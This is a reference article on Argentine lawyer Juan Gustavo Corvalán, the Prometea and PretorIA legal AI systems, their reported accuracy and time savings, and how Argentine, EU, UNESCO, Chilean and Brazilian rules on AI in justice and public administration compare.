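# Juan Gustavo Corvalán on regulating AI in Argentina and Latin America

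## Who Corvalán is and the choices a country faces in regulating AI

Juan Gustavo Corvalán is an Argentine administrative lawyer who works on artificial intelligence (AI) in courts and public administration. He directs the Innovation and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the University of Buenos Aires law faculty (UBA-IALAB). He also co-created Prometea, an AI system that the Buenos Aires city prosecution service has developed since 2017 to help its staff prepare legal documents and predict the solution to a case. He has written about the legal limits that such systems need and directed a comparison of AI rules in Europe, Asia and the Americas.

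### Career and current posts

Corvalán comes from Cutral Co, a town in the Patagonian province of Neuquén. In a talk reported by the local news site Cutral Co al Instante, he said he attended state schools in the province, then earned a law degree at the University of Buenos Aires, a doctorate in law and a master's degree in AI, and spent time studying at Oxford and MIT. He recalled that he and his colleagues started developing predictive systems in 2016 and 2017, when people looked at them as if to ask what they were doing.

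He was already a public official by then. The City of Buenos Aires has courts and prosecutors separate from those of the surrounding province, and Corvalán was a judge in its administrative and tax courts. When he published *Inteligencia artificial* (2018), a paper in a Brazilian journal of constitutional law, he was the city's deputy attorney general for administrative and tax matters. The deputy attorney general gives legal opinions on appeals that reach the city's highest court, the Tribunal Superior de Justicia. His office issued 912 of these opinions in 2016, not counting criminal matters. Prometea, his own system, had its first trials in the office he ran.

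The dates of his term are less clear. The latest dated evidence that he was deputy attorney general is *Prometea* (2020), an article he signed with that title and as co-director of UBA-IALAB. The account of his talk in the local news outlet Cutral Co al Instante, undated but online by May 2025, doesn't mention the post. It describes him as director of UBA-IALAB, academic director of postgraduate programmes on AI and law at the University of Buenos Aires, the Collège de Paris and the University of Salamanca, and co-creator of PretorIA, a related AI system for Colombia's Constitutional Court. The omission is only weak evidence that he has left the prosecution service, and it remains unclear whether he holds the post in late 2026. The best available evidence of his current work, now about a year and a half old, is that he directs the laboratory and the teaching programmes.

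### UBA-IALAB

UBA-IALAB is a university laboratory that both studies and develops software. According to Corvalán's 2020 article, the laboratory and the prosecution service created Prometea together. The laboratory also works with governments. It and the province of Neuquén organised the summit on AI, energy and water where the talk above was given. A plan for a legal innovation laboratory at the National University of Córdoba (UNC) includes joint work with UBA-IALAB.

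UBA-IALAB's teaching grew directly out of Prometea. Its *Programa Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho*, a syllabus from the Covid-19 period, describes a course for lawyers, judges, officials, managers and programmers. Each student had to write an innovation project of up to 20 pages, using the "Prometea experience" as a guide. The stated aim was to train lawyers who could join the teams that design, develop or audit AI systems. A UBA-IALAB flyer lists Corvalán as the programme's director.

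Rules were already a large part of that course. Students covered states' human rights obligations, data protection law in Latin America and Europe, Canada's directive on automated decision-making and the European charter on AI in judicial systems. The laboratory published a full comparison of foreign rules some years later.

### His main writings in date order

- 2017: *Hacia una administración pública digital* and *Administración pública digital e inteligente*, two articles on how public administration changes as it moves from paper to digital files and then to AI.
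- July 2017: *Inteligencia artificial y derechos humanos*, a first approach to AI and human rights, in two parts, for the legal daily *Diario DPI*.
- August 2017: *Historias clínicas digitales*, with Silvia Gimbatti, on digital medical records and the large stores of health data that they create.
- August 2017: *El peligro de la inteligencia artificial como oráculo del sistema penal*, a column for the news site Infobae that warns against treating AI as an oracle in criminal justice.
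- 2018: *Inteligencia artificial*, in which Corvalán presents Prometea and argues that nobody can design adequate rules for AI without knowing how it works. He compares the case with the laws on food and medicines.
- 2018 and 2019: an article and a digital book on employment, both with Luis Cevasco, whose support he credits for the prosecution service's work on technology. The book concludes that the mass technological unemployment that Keynes foresaw is growing more distant.
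- About 2019: Corvalán and Palumbo, in *Inteligencia artificial y trabajo*, argue that automation mostly replaces tasks and seldom whole jobs. They broke the work of Corvalán's own office into 169 tasks and judged that software could take over 54 of them completely, 41 in part and 74 not at all.
- 2020: *Prometea*, a builder's account of the system, in which Corvalán argues that AI should assist judges without replacing them and that people must be able to trace how it reaches a result.
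- Late 2022 or after: an article on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content on request) such as ChatGPT, which Wierzba (2025), a professor of civil law at the same university, cites in her own work.
- Mid-2023: the comparison of AI rules by Corvalán, Sánchez Caparrós and colleagues (2024), in *Propuestas de regulación y recomendaciones de inteligencia artificial en el mundo*. The team recommends no model in its conclusions and looks to the European Union (EU) to show what binding rules do in practice.

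The last item is dated 2024, but the text is older. In it, the team describes New York City's enforcement of its law on AI in hiring, planned to start on 5 July 2023, as still in the future.

Corvalán's work on building AI overlapped with his work on regulating it. In mid-2017, while his office was developing Prometea, he was writing about human rights and the dangers of AI in criminal justice. In his earlier papers, he starts with a system, usually his own, and asks what limits it needs. The 2023 comparison starts instead with legal texts, and Prometea is no longer the subject. The team's first reason for its selection was that the European Parliament was then debating a regulation that would apply across the whole EU.

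### How much weight each kind of source bears

The papers Corvalán wrote alone are the best evidence of what he thinks, as long as the reader keeps their dates in mind. The 2018 paper dates from 2017, since the journal received it that September and accepted it in December. The papers' figures on Prometea's performance deserve more caution, because they are a developer's measurements of his own product.

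Corvalán's joint papers show a position he was willing to share with his co-authors. Julián Palumbo, who wrote with him on work and automation, headed a department in the same prosecution service as Corvalán, so their study of office tasks is also an insiders' account.

The 2023 comparison needs more care as evidence of Corvalán's own views. He directed it, Mariana Sánchez Caparrós and Melisa Raban coordinated it, and four researchers worked on it. Most of its pages summarise other people's laws and proposals, which doesn't show that Corvalán supports them. The team writes as "we" when it gives an opinion, so those opinions are the team's, not necessarily his. A course syllabus is even weaker evidence, because it shows which subjects the laboratory thought worth teaching but not what its director thinks about them.

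Corvalán is often blunter in talks and press interviews than in the papers, but reporters choose which of his words to quote, and the setting shapes what he says. In Neuquén, he told an audience of officials, companies and students that rejecting and denying AI is "the worst thing we can do as a society". That is good evidence of his general attitude to the technology, but it doesn't show whether he wants a strict law, a light one or none.

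### The choices in regulating AI

Latin American legislators are now making these choices. Universidad de los Andes (2026), in Colombia, counted 716 binding rules and draft rules on AI in 23 countries and territories of Latin America and the Caribbean by 3 July 2026. More than 80% of them were introduced in 2023 or later. Peru passed an AI law in 2023, while neighbouring Chile adopted a national policy early but still had no general law.

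One choice is between hard law and soft law. Hard law consists of binding rules, such as statutes, with legal consequences for breaking them. Under one example, New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, as Corvalán and colleagues describe it, employers that use AI to rank job candidates must have independent auditors check the tool for bias and must tell candidates that an automated system is in use. Employers that break these rules face fines. The auditors calculate the tool's effect on protected groups of candidates but don't examine how the algorithm reaches its results.

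Soft law consists of recommendations, principles and guidelines that are not binding by themselves. According to the same team, Japan adopted this approach in 2019 and was still following it when it published its AI white paper in April 2023. It avoided a binding framework so as not to slow innovation, and proposed that government and industry write policy tools together. Guidelines are quicker to revise than a statute, which matters when the technology changes every few months, but a person harmed by an AI system cannot sue under a guideline as she could under a statute.

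Soft law can also become binding. The British government's March 2023 white paper set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and at first left existing regulators to apply them at their discretion. The government said it might later legally require regulators to take the principles into account.

A country also has to decide how broadly a single law should apply. Two 2026 bills in Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina, differ in scope. The *Régimen jurídico aplicable para el uso responsable de la inteligencia artificial* would be a general statute for AI that anyone introduces, distributes, uses or sells in the country. The *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, Transparencia Algorítmica y Protección de Datos Personales* would apply only to AI that the national state designs, buys or uses.

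Regulators, not only legislatures, can set rules for a sector. Argentina's Central Bank, for example, requires the financial institutions it supervises to document why they use AI and to tell customers when a service relies on it. A sector regulator knows its field and can write precise duties, but sectors whose regulators haven't acted are left without such rules. A general statute covers those sectors too, but its wording is vaguer because the same articles have to fit a hospital, a bank and a music service.

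Risk-based regulation is one answer to that difficulty. Its rules grow stricter with the harm a use of AI could do, up to prohibition. The standard example is the European Commission's April 2021 proposal, which became the EU AI Act in 2024. The proposal banned certain practices outright, such as scoring people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour when public authorities use the score to treat them unfairly. It classed software that sorts job applications as high-risk, so a company could sell it only after testing it and had to keep managing its risks for as long as it stayed in use. The same category included tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, which is close to what Corvalán and his colleagues designed Prometea to do.

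Corvalán had made a similar distinction before the Commission published its proposal. In his 2018 paper, he wrote that an algorithm that recommends music is very different from one that predicts an illness or decides whether a prisoner should get parole, so the law should examine particular areas and rights separately. This idea is compatible with risk-based regulation, but it is much less developed than a system of legal categories with duties attached to each.

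A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company or public body can test new technology under relaxed or adapted rules. In its white paper, the British government committed to creating one for AI, so that it could learn how regulation affects new systems before deciding whether to change the rules. Japan's white paper recommended making the country's existing sandboxes faster and easier to use. A country can combine a sandbox with any of the other choices, but it needs an authority with the staff to watch the test and the legal power to relax existing rules. The British plan could work without an AI statute because regulators there already had rules of their own that applied to companies using AI.

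## AI inside public bodies: Prometea and the safeguards he proposes

Prometea is a tool for offices that write many similar documents. It combines a chat window, programmed rules that fill in templates, and machine learning that sorts legal texts by the words and phrases they share. Minaggia writes in *La inteligencia artificial en el derecho penal* (2023) that Prometea was used early on to handle claims by people who had asked the Buenos Aires city government for a housing subsidy. The developers could work from the many earlier rulings on such claims by the city's highest court. Minaggia is a lawyer in the public defender's service and writes critically about predictive software in courts.

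### From case number to draft

Corvalán's team started with more than 2,400 judgments and 1,400 of the prosecution service's own opinions. They grouped these by topic and trained the software to recognise the wording typical of each group. The accounts by Corvalán, Corvalán and Palumbo and Minaggia together give the following steps for a new file:

1. A staff member types in the case number.
2. Prometea checks whether the file contains the necessary documents, such as a copy of the claim. If something is missing, it returns the result "no autosuficiencia", meaning that the file is incomplete.
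3. It finds the lower courts' judgments in the case among more than 300,000 documents on digital portals.
4. It compares them with the earlier cases in its database and takes the outcome of the matching cases as its prediction, all in less than 20 seconds.
5. It puts a series of questions to the user and completes a draft opinion.
6. A person reviews the draft before the office sends it to the court.

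Prometea therefore predicts by matching a case to earlier ones, without working out what the law requires. This method does little for a claimant with a new argument, and if the court's earlier decisions were wrong, the draft will repeat the mistake. The review in the last step has to catch both problems.

### A worked case: traffic accidents

Corvalán's fullest example is a lawsuit over a traffic accident. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. The causal link breaks, and the defendant owes nothing, if the accident was the fault of the victim or of someone the defendant isn't responsible for, or if it resulted from an event outside anyone's control. Corvalán's team trained Prometea to determine whether the causal link was broken.

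The team used 400 judgments by trial courts. Lawyers read a first sample, noted the wording that goes with an intact or a broken link, and attached a legal result to each type of accident. Programmers turned this into code, and the software then suggested more keywords, which the lawyers accepted, improved or rejected. A user enters a judgment and gets back an answer with the main phrases behind it, such as those about the victim's fault. Appeal judges can use the system to see whether a lower court's judgment fits their own earlier decisions.

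In the first test, the software was right in 81.4% of cases. After the lawyers refined the keywords, it was right in 83 of 86, or 96.5%. The earlier rate matches 70 out of 86, so the team may have measured both rates on the same judgments. If so, part of the improvement could come from fitting the keywords to those texts.

The team then tried Prometea on 18 randomly chosen judgments in Buenos Aires Province, where one court district had started using it in August 2019. The software took four minutes. People then read the files to check its answers and counted 17 (94.4%) as correct. Two of those 17 files had nothing to do with traffic, and the software rightly passed them to a person. For the other 15, it answered that the link held. A program that always gave this answer would also have got those 15 right, so the trial doesn't show that Prometea can detect a broken link.

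The weakest result came from the City of Buenos Aires, where Prometea was right on 73.3% of 258 judgments. Corvalán considers this very positive because the software had no training on City judgments, although he also lists the City among the main sources of the 400. He expects more than 90% after training. But by his team's count, the link held in 90.7% of the City's traffic cases. If the 258 judgments had a similar mix, a program that always answered "the link held" would have scored higher than Prometea without finding a single broken link. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure here, and Corvalán doesn't report how many of the broken links Prometea found.

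These tests also used finished judgments as input. A judge had already dealt with causation in them, so the scores measure how well the software classifies a decision more than how well it forecasts one. Corvalán's best-known figure is a 96% success rate in cases about housing, education and work, but he does not say how many cases it is based on.

### Time saved

Corvalán reports large savings across several public bodies:

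| Task | By hand | With Prometea |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 opinions on housing rights | 174 days | 45 days |
| Tax enforcement judgments in one month | 255 | 1,440 |
| 6,000 corrections to civil registry entries | 8 months | 2 months |
| One set of procurement terms | 2 hours | 1 minute |
| One resolution of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights | at least 1 hour | 4 minutes |

These figures come from the developers, and some look like projections based on the time each document takes. Stringhini (2018), in *Administración Pública Inteligente*, reports that a registry correction takes 11 minutes by hand, which makes 720 a month for one worker, compared with 3,960 a month with Prometea. Stringhini coordinates the University of Buenos Aires course on AI and law, so her article isn't independent confirmation.

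A 2020 evaluation published by the Inter-American Development Bank, which Minaggia quotes, is more useful. It reports that an opinion took an average of 72 minutes without Prometea and 18 with it. The office used Prometea for 459 of the 901 opinions it signed in 2019, according to the evaluation, so the saving applied to about half of that year's opinions. The passages Minaggia quotes cover the time taken but not whether the drafts were correct.

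### The presentation to the Organization of American States

On 22 August 2018, Corvalán presented Prometea in Washington to the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States, where the member states' representatives meet. Corvalán condensed the presentation into four points:

- **Redesign before automating.** Many offices that go digital only swap paper bureaucracy for clicks, open windows and copying and pasting. They should rethink their procedures, put their data in order, consider vulnerable groups' access to technology, and automate without eliminating jobs.
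- **Prometea as an example.** A public body in Argentina developed the system entirely in-house and trained it for use in the Inter-American Court. He wants similar tools to speed up permits, appointments and the resolution of disputes.
- **Automation that "humanises".** Machines can take over routine, repetitive or unhealthy tasks and leave people free for harder work, so automation shouldn't become a source of unemployment.
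- **Limits on AI.** Public bodies need transparent and traceable algorithms, the greatest possible access to them, non-discrimination, and mandatory human supervision of both the process and the decisions.

His 2020 article makes two of these limits more precise. Where AI affects health, liberty, security or other fundamental rights, Corvalán wants people to be able to get an "understandable explanation" of the criteria behind a result. He adds that Prometea uses only algorithms whose path to a result can be traced step by step, a standard that rules out many modern systems.

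Corvalán is less strict about human control. He writes that AI cannot replace the authority of institutions, so a system that decides on its own "cannot be the rule", but he doesn't say what the exceptions might be. He also accepts that software can produce some documents without human intervention, so his condition applies mainly to decisions.

Corvalán's presentation calls for "principles and rules" but doesn't specify whether these should be hard law or soft law. Stringhini went further and called for a national statute on administrative procedure that would regulate intelligent systems, officials' powers and people's rights. Neither Corvalán's presentation nor his 2020 article contains this proposal.

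### Public employees

Corvalán bases his view of jobs on what happened in his own office. Staff there used to look for an old file on a similar case, save it under a new name and type in the new details. Corvalán and Palumbo report that six people moved from routine tasks to new or more complex ones once Prometea did this work. Software that downloads documents in batches freed two people from a job that had filled much of their day. The office used the time for legal research, digests of case law and work with other courts.

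The two authors' conditions for this are that managers train staff early and that court employees work alongside the people who design and train the system. In his presentation, Corvalán also calls for supporting workers whose age or lack of training makes them "digitally vulnerable".

This is evidence that an office can retrain people instead of dismissing them, but only weak evidence that other offices will, because it covers six people in one office whose head also created the system. A government under pressure to save money could use the same time savings to cut jobs, and Corvalán proposes no rule to prevent that. The authors also wrote before generative AI became widespread. They said that critical thinking and problem-solving under high uncertainty were beyond automation "for now" and that they would have to keep revising their list of tasks.

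### PretorIA and the Colombian trial

The most important test of the idea abroad was in Colombia. Its Constitutional Court receives about 2,700 *tutelas* (fast-track claims to protect fundamental rights) a day, about 1,400 of which concern health. The developers wanted software to pick out the most urgent. Corvalán and Palumbo report that they trained it on 2,016 judgments and that it extracted 32 priority cases from them in under two minutes. They say a person would need 96 working days, at about 21 judgments a day.

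Errors in sorting cases are harder to notice than errors in drafting decisions, even though sorting looks safer. If the software misses an urgent health claim, the claimant waits, and there is no bad draft for anyone to see. Corvalán and Palumbo don't say how many urgent cases the software overlooked, or whether a person would have chosen the same 32.

Their article and Corvalán's 2020 article describe this work as part of Prometea and don't use the name PretorIA, the Colombian system he co-created. The figures therefore come from the early trial and don't show how PretorIA performs in the court's daily work.

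### Objections to predictive systems in justice

Opacity is the objection that Corvalán answers most fully. Minaggia illustrates it with the case of Eric Loomis. A court in the US state of Wisconsin sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. His lawyers argued that they couldn't challenge the score without knowing how the program weighed its factors. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, finding that the score hadn't been decisive. Corvalán replies that every algorithm in Prometea is traceable, and Minaggia accepts that this sets it apart from programs like COMPAS. But even if prosecutors can trace how the system works, the person on the other side of the case may not be able to. Corvalán's call for the greatest possible access to algorithms suggests that this person should have access too,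 though he doesn't say who should get it or when.

Minaggia also argues that software learns the prejudices in past decisions and makes them look objective. Her main examples are criminal risk scores in the United States, where the police arrest members of some minorities more often and members of those groups then get higher risk scores. Prometea's housing predictions don't score people in this way, but they repeat earlier outcomes. Corvalán lists non-discrimination among his conditions, yet in the 2020 article he reports no test of whether errors affect some claimants more than others.

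Another worry, raised by Minaggia, is that judges may feel pressure to follow a program because people believe it is reliable. Corvalán answers that a person checks each prediction, but one of his own arguments weakens that safeguard. In a 2019 text that Minaggia quotes, Corvalán writes that when Prometea proposes a solution, there is a 96% probability that the case is substantially identical to another. He argues that the office should then give the same answer, or it would violate equality and legal certainty. An official who accepts this will need a strong reason to depart from the draft. Corvalán also misuses the number, because a 96% success rate over many cases doesn't show that a particular case is identical to an earlier one. The best test of human control would be how often reviewers change the drafts, but neither author gives that figure.

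Corvalán offers no comparable solution to the problem of developers testing their own product. The development bank's evaluation partly addresses this problem for time saved, but every accuracy figure in his 2020 article comes from his own team.

### What prosecution services have since adopted

Argentina's prosecution services now have internal AI rules that overlap with many of his conditions. The national service, which is separate from the city service where Prometea began, created an AI programme in May 2025 through the Ministerio Público Fiscal de la Nación's *Resolución PGN 14/25* (2025). The programme assesses projects from individual offices, drafts guidelines and organises training.

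The Ministerio Público Fiscal's *Relevamiento institucional sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), published in August 2026, reports a survey of its staff taken a year earlier. The 2,339 respondents, almost 40% of the staff, volunteered, so they may not represent their colleagues. About a third had used AI at work, 77.7% wanted guaranteed human supervision, and 27.4% saw the replacement of human functions as an obstacle. Among those who saw risks in AI, 68% feared over-dependence and a loss of critical judgement. Of the roughly 700 who described how they used AI's answers at work, only three said they used them unchanged. It is reassuring that so few reported deferring to AI, but they were describing their own behaviour, and the survey didn't measure how carefully they checked the answers.

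On 4 September 2026, the Ministerio Público Fiscal de la Nación issued binding guidelines on AI in *Resolución PGN 64/26* (2026). Each tool is assigned one of four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable. Tools at the second-highest level need formal authorisation. This level includes some tools that affect access to public services, so it could plausibly cover a program that drafts opinions on housing subsidies. For now, staff may not enter personal data or information from pending cases into public chatbots.

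A year earlier, the Ministerio Público de la provincia de Buenos Aires had issued its *Marco normativo y estratégico para la adopción responsable de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), which covers only generative AI and limits staff to an in-house platform called ChatIA. Even there, staff may not enter information from pending cases unless the Ministerio Público approves a new use. Prometea would need that approval because it starts from the file of a pending case.

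| Condition | Corvalán | National guidelines | Provincial framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | A step-by-step path to each result | Reasonable understanding of the tool, with activity logs | Examination of the tool's workings where technically possible |
| Human control | Mandatory supervision of process and decisions | Qualified staff who can reject results and stop the tool | No delegation of substantive decisions; users verify every output |
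| Public employees | Retraining and no job cuts | Permanent training programme | Training for users |
| Evaluation | No evaluator named | Internal audit unit | The department that built ChatIA, with a management control office |

The national and provincial rules do not promise to protect jobs, which is the condition most specific to Corvalán. They are also looser on traceability. Nobody can trace a large language model's steps to an answer as he describes for Prometea, so both services rely more on people checking the output. Read literally, his 2020 standard would bar such models from decisions that affect fundamental rights.

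None of the four documents cites Corvalán, UBA-IALAB or Prometea. The national service credits its principles to bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD, and the provincial bibliography includes a 2024 ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court. Corvalán's conditions came before these rules, but the overlap between them is not evidence that he influenced the rules.

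## Foreign and international rules: the EU AI Act, UNESCO, Chile and Brazil

In mid-2023, Corvalán's laboratory moved from safeguards for one system to the laws governments were drafting for AI in general. He directed a comparison of draft and adopted rules from several jurisdictions, along with two white papers. It came out while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, so its chapters on Europe describe drafts rather than the final law.

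### What the team selected and why

Corvalán and colleagues put the EU first because its regulation was far-reaching and they saw the European Parliament as a forerunner in trustworthy AI. They chose the bills of neighbouring Chile and Brazil as those closest to Argentina. The OECD's principles and China's rules on generative AI widened the range of views. New York City's hiring law and a Californian bill on automated decisions were examples of legislation aimed at a narrow set of uses. They added the British and Japanese white papers, which proposed no AI-specific legislation, as material for a national strategy.

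Corvalán's team covered only three Latin American countries, Chile, Brazil and Argentina, and made no proposals of its own. *Radiografía normativa* (2024), a survey published some months later by the digital rights organisation Access Now, has chapters on bills in eight Latin American countries, including Colombia, Peru and Mexico. It ends with proposals for regulation centred on human rights.

The team summarised each text under headings such as principles, banned practices, high-risk systems and sandboxes, and added a chart comparing some of the texts. It didn't estimate what any of the rules would cost or ask whether Argentina had an authority able to enforce them.

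Its account of the EU is the most detailed, because it follows the regulation through three versions. The first was the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, extended the proposal's ban on social scoring to private companies in December 2022. It also wanted to keep systems out of the high-risk category if they were unlikely to seriously violate fundamental rights. The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The bans it added included emotion recognition at work and the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet.

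The table compares the Parliament's position with the two South American bills, as the team summarised them in 2023.

| | European Parliament | Chile | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Nine, including live biometric identification in public places | Four, with exceptions for some police uses of biometric identification | Three, including abusive social scoring by government |
| High-risk uses in justice | Helping courts or administrative bodies to research and apply the law | Investigating and interpreting facts that could amount to a crime | Helping judicial authorities to investigate facts and apply the law |
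| Main step before a high-risk use | Assessment of the effects on fundamental rights | Authorisation, after plans for managing risks and data | Risk classification, then an algorithmic impact assessment |
| Redress | Right to an explanation | Civil liability among the bill's aims | Rights to an explanation and to challenge decisions; strict liability |

Brazil's bill, which a commission of jurists had prepared for the Senate, went furthest in helping people harmed by AI. It imposed strict liability for high-risk systems, so victims would not have to prove fault. For other systems, it presumed fault and left the defendant to disprove it. Chile's bill put more weight on control in advance by requiring official authorisation for high-risk systems.

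### What the team concluded

In conclusions of about half a page, the team found that most of the texts set out principles and that some combine banned practices with specific duties for high-risk systems. In general, the team wrote, "they all have similar characteristics". Few texts dealt expressly with generative AI, apart from China's rules and the Parliament's amendments.

The claimed similarity holds for the EU, Chile and Brazil but not for the whole selection. Japan had decided against binding rules, New York's law covered a single use, and China required generated content to respect socialist values. The resemblance between the Chilean and European texts is also not a coincidence. The team described Chile's risk categories as similar to the EU's, and several of the bans match almost word for word. Chile's agreement with the EU is therefore little evidence that the EU's model works.

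The team believed that approval of the EU regulation would be "key" because it would be the first broad, binding AI regulation. Once the regulation was in force, people could see what effects such provisions have in practice.

The team took a wait-and-see view of the EU regulation. It thought the regulation important enough to watch and described the Parliament approvingly as a forerunner, but it didn't recommend that Argentina copy the regulation. It expected to learn the effects of hard law from experience, which suggests that it didn't yet claim to know them. Stringhini, one of the team's four researchers, had called for a national statute in 2018. The team neither repeated nor rejected that call in its conclusions, so they don't show whether Corvalán supports or opposes a general AI law.

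### The EU Act's prohibited and high-risk tiers

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. Argentine legislators can now work from the adopted text. Their Congress's library covers it in a dossier on foreign AI law (Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación, 2025).

The top tier covers prohibited practices, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, manipulation that causes significant harm, and predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of them. The final text restricts live biometric identification less than the Parliament's position did. Police may still use it in public places for a few purposes, such as searching for a missing person.

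High-risk systems form the next tier. A system can fall into this tier because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, public benefits, policing, migration and justice. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation, enable logging and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

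Annex III also has a filter, which grew out of the Council's concern about catching harmless software. A listed system escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing a decision. It must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
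- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The filter is never available to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on it must document its reasons.

### Classifying a system like Prometea

The classification below is this reference's own, and neither Corvalán nor his team has expressed it. The Act doesn't govern the original Prometea in Buenos Aires, so the classification assumes that a prosecution service in an EU country built and used a copy.

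Prometea is a bundle of tools, and the Act classifies AI systems by intended use. fAIr LAC, the Inter-American Development Bank's initiative on responsible AI, groups Prometea's functions as assistance, automation, classification and detection, and "prediction without black box". Some of the automation may not count as AI under the Act, because its definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. A program that fills in a procurement template from a fixed set of questions probably falls outside the Act.

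Prometea's predictive function for housing cases, by contrast, closely fits a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers systems that a judicial authority uses, or that someone uses on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. Prometea finds the matching precedents, predicts the outcome and drafts an opinion for the court.

It is less certain whether the user fits, because a prosecution service isn't a court and European legal systems differ on whether prosecutors count as judicial authorities. The Parliament's 2023 text also covered administrative bodies, which would have made this question less important, but the final text dropped them. A reader who relied only on the 2023 comparison would think the category is wider than it is.

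The same function might also count as high-risk because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance, and the recitals mention housing assistance. This ground is open to dispute too, since the prosecution service doesn't grant the subsidy. But the software helps shape an official opinion on whether a claimant should receive it, and the two grounds together make the high-risk label the safer reading.

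| Function | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a file is complete | Not high-risk | Narrow procedural task |
| Finding earlier judgments | Probably not high-risk | Preparatory, if the tool only searches |
| Predicting an outcome and drafting a housing opinion | Probably high-risk | Influences the legal assessment |
| Comparing a traffic judgment with an appeal court's earlier decisions | Probably high-risk | Feeds into a new judicial decision |
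| Picking out urgent health claims for a constitutional court | Disputed, but probably high-risk | The order of cases can affect a claimant's health |

The traffic tool comes closest to the exception for detecting patterns, since it shows appeal judges whether a judgment departs from their own past decisions. The exception would fit an audit done after a case had closed, but in an appeal the judges still have to decide, and the comparison can influence them.

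The health claims are the hardest to classify under the Act. Its recitals treat sorting incoming documents into categories as a narrow procedural task, and they exclude purely administrative support from the justice category. A tool that sorts claims by subject could qualify for these exceptions, but ranking claims by urgency requires interpreting the facts of each one, and a mistake can delay a ruling on someone's medical treatment.

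The drafting tool would still be high-risk under the Act if a person approved every draft, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing the tool must also be able to recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much. Corvalán's argument from equality would make that harder, because it gives reviewers a reason to accept the draft.

The high-risk label would fill some gaps in Corvalán's own safeguards, such as who should get access to information about an algorithm. Under the Act, someone harmed by a decision can ask the body that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Even this right is hard to apply to Prometea, because the prosecution service gives an opinion and the court decides. The Act is also less demanding than his 2020 standard on traceability, since users must be able to interpret a high-risk system's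 output but nobody has to trace every step.

The EU AI Act would do little about developers who test their own product, because providers of justice and benefits systems check their own compliance without an outside body. They must test the system against measures they choose in advance and state its accuracy in the instructions. If the traffic tool's provider chose to measure how many broken causal links the tool found, the instructions would give users a figure missing from Corvalán's article.

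Brazil's and Chile's 2023 bills would have applied different rules to the same tool. Brazil's bill had a justice category similar to the EU's and would have made the state strictly liable for harm. Chile's justice category covered only facts that could amount to a crime, so it would have excluded a housing claim, but the bill's separate category for public assistance could have applied.

### UNESCO's Recommendation and Corvalán's silence on it

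In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a soft-law recommendation on the ethics of AI. The official Spanish edition is *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2022). Under the recommendation, states should apply its provisions voluntarily, through legislation where necessary. They should assess the ethical impact of AI systems, keep a person or legal entity responsible for what those systems do, and not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

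Two of its requests are directly relevant to Corvalán's work. States should train judges to deal with AI, and if courts use it, they should protect judicial independence and human oversight. Governments should also work with employers and others on a fair transition for workers at risk, including retraining and support for people who cannot retrain. Corvalán had already included human oversight and retraining among his conditions.

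He had set out these conditions in 2018 and 2020, before the Recommendation existed, and there is no evidence that UNESCO took them from him. The 2023 comparison has a chapter on the OECD's principles but none on UNESCO. It mentions the Recommendation only as one of three foundations of Argentina's guidelines for public bodies.

Corvalán has no traceable public statement on the Recommendation, and UBA-IALAB has no traceable joint project with UNESCO. Cutral Co al Instante lists the UN and the Organization of American States among the places where he has lectured, but this doesn't show that he worked with UNESCO. The nearest text is *Principios éticos para una inteligencia artificial antropocéntrica*, a column for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute by Mariana Sánchez Caparrós, a researcher at the laboratory who helped coordinate the 2023 comparison. She looks for shared ground among documents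 on AI ethics, including UNESCO's work. Her column shows the laboratory's interest in the subject but doesn't establish its director's views.

UNESCO has since published guidelines specifically for courts. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025) describes 15 principles and recommendations for both judicial organisations and individual judges, with an emphasis on human oversight and the ability to audit a system. The guidelines are now a closer benchmark for Prometea and PretorIA than the general Recommendation. No comment by Corvalán on them has been found.

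### The 2023 judgement after three years

The team was right that the EU would adopt a broad binding law, but too optimistic about how soon the law would show its effects. According to Fundación Carolina (2026), a Spanish public foundation, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was originally due to apply in full from 2 August 2026. The prohibitions started to apply in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models, including those behind generative AI, in August 2025.

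The high-risk duties were due later, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses in Annex III, such as justice and public benefits, the new deadline would be December 2027 at the latest. By December 2026, those duties would have been in force for four months under the original timetable, but would still be a year away under the proposed one. Either way, there would be little practice to study on the duties that matter most to a public body with a system like Prometea. The proposal is also a small piece of evidence about hard law, since one of the Commission's reasons was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply weren't ready.

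Brazil's Senate passed a revised version of the bill in December 2024 without waiting for European results and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where it was still pending at the end of 2025. The vote shows continuing support in the Senate for risk-based regulation, but the rules' practical effects can't be observed while the bill is pending.

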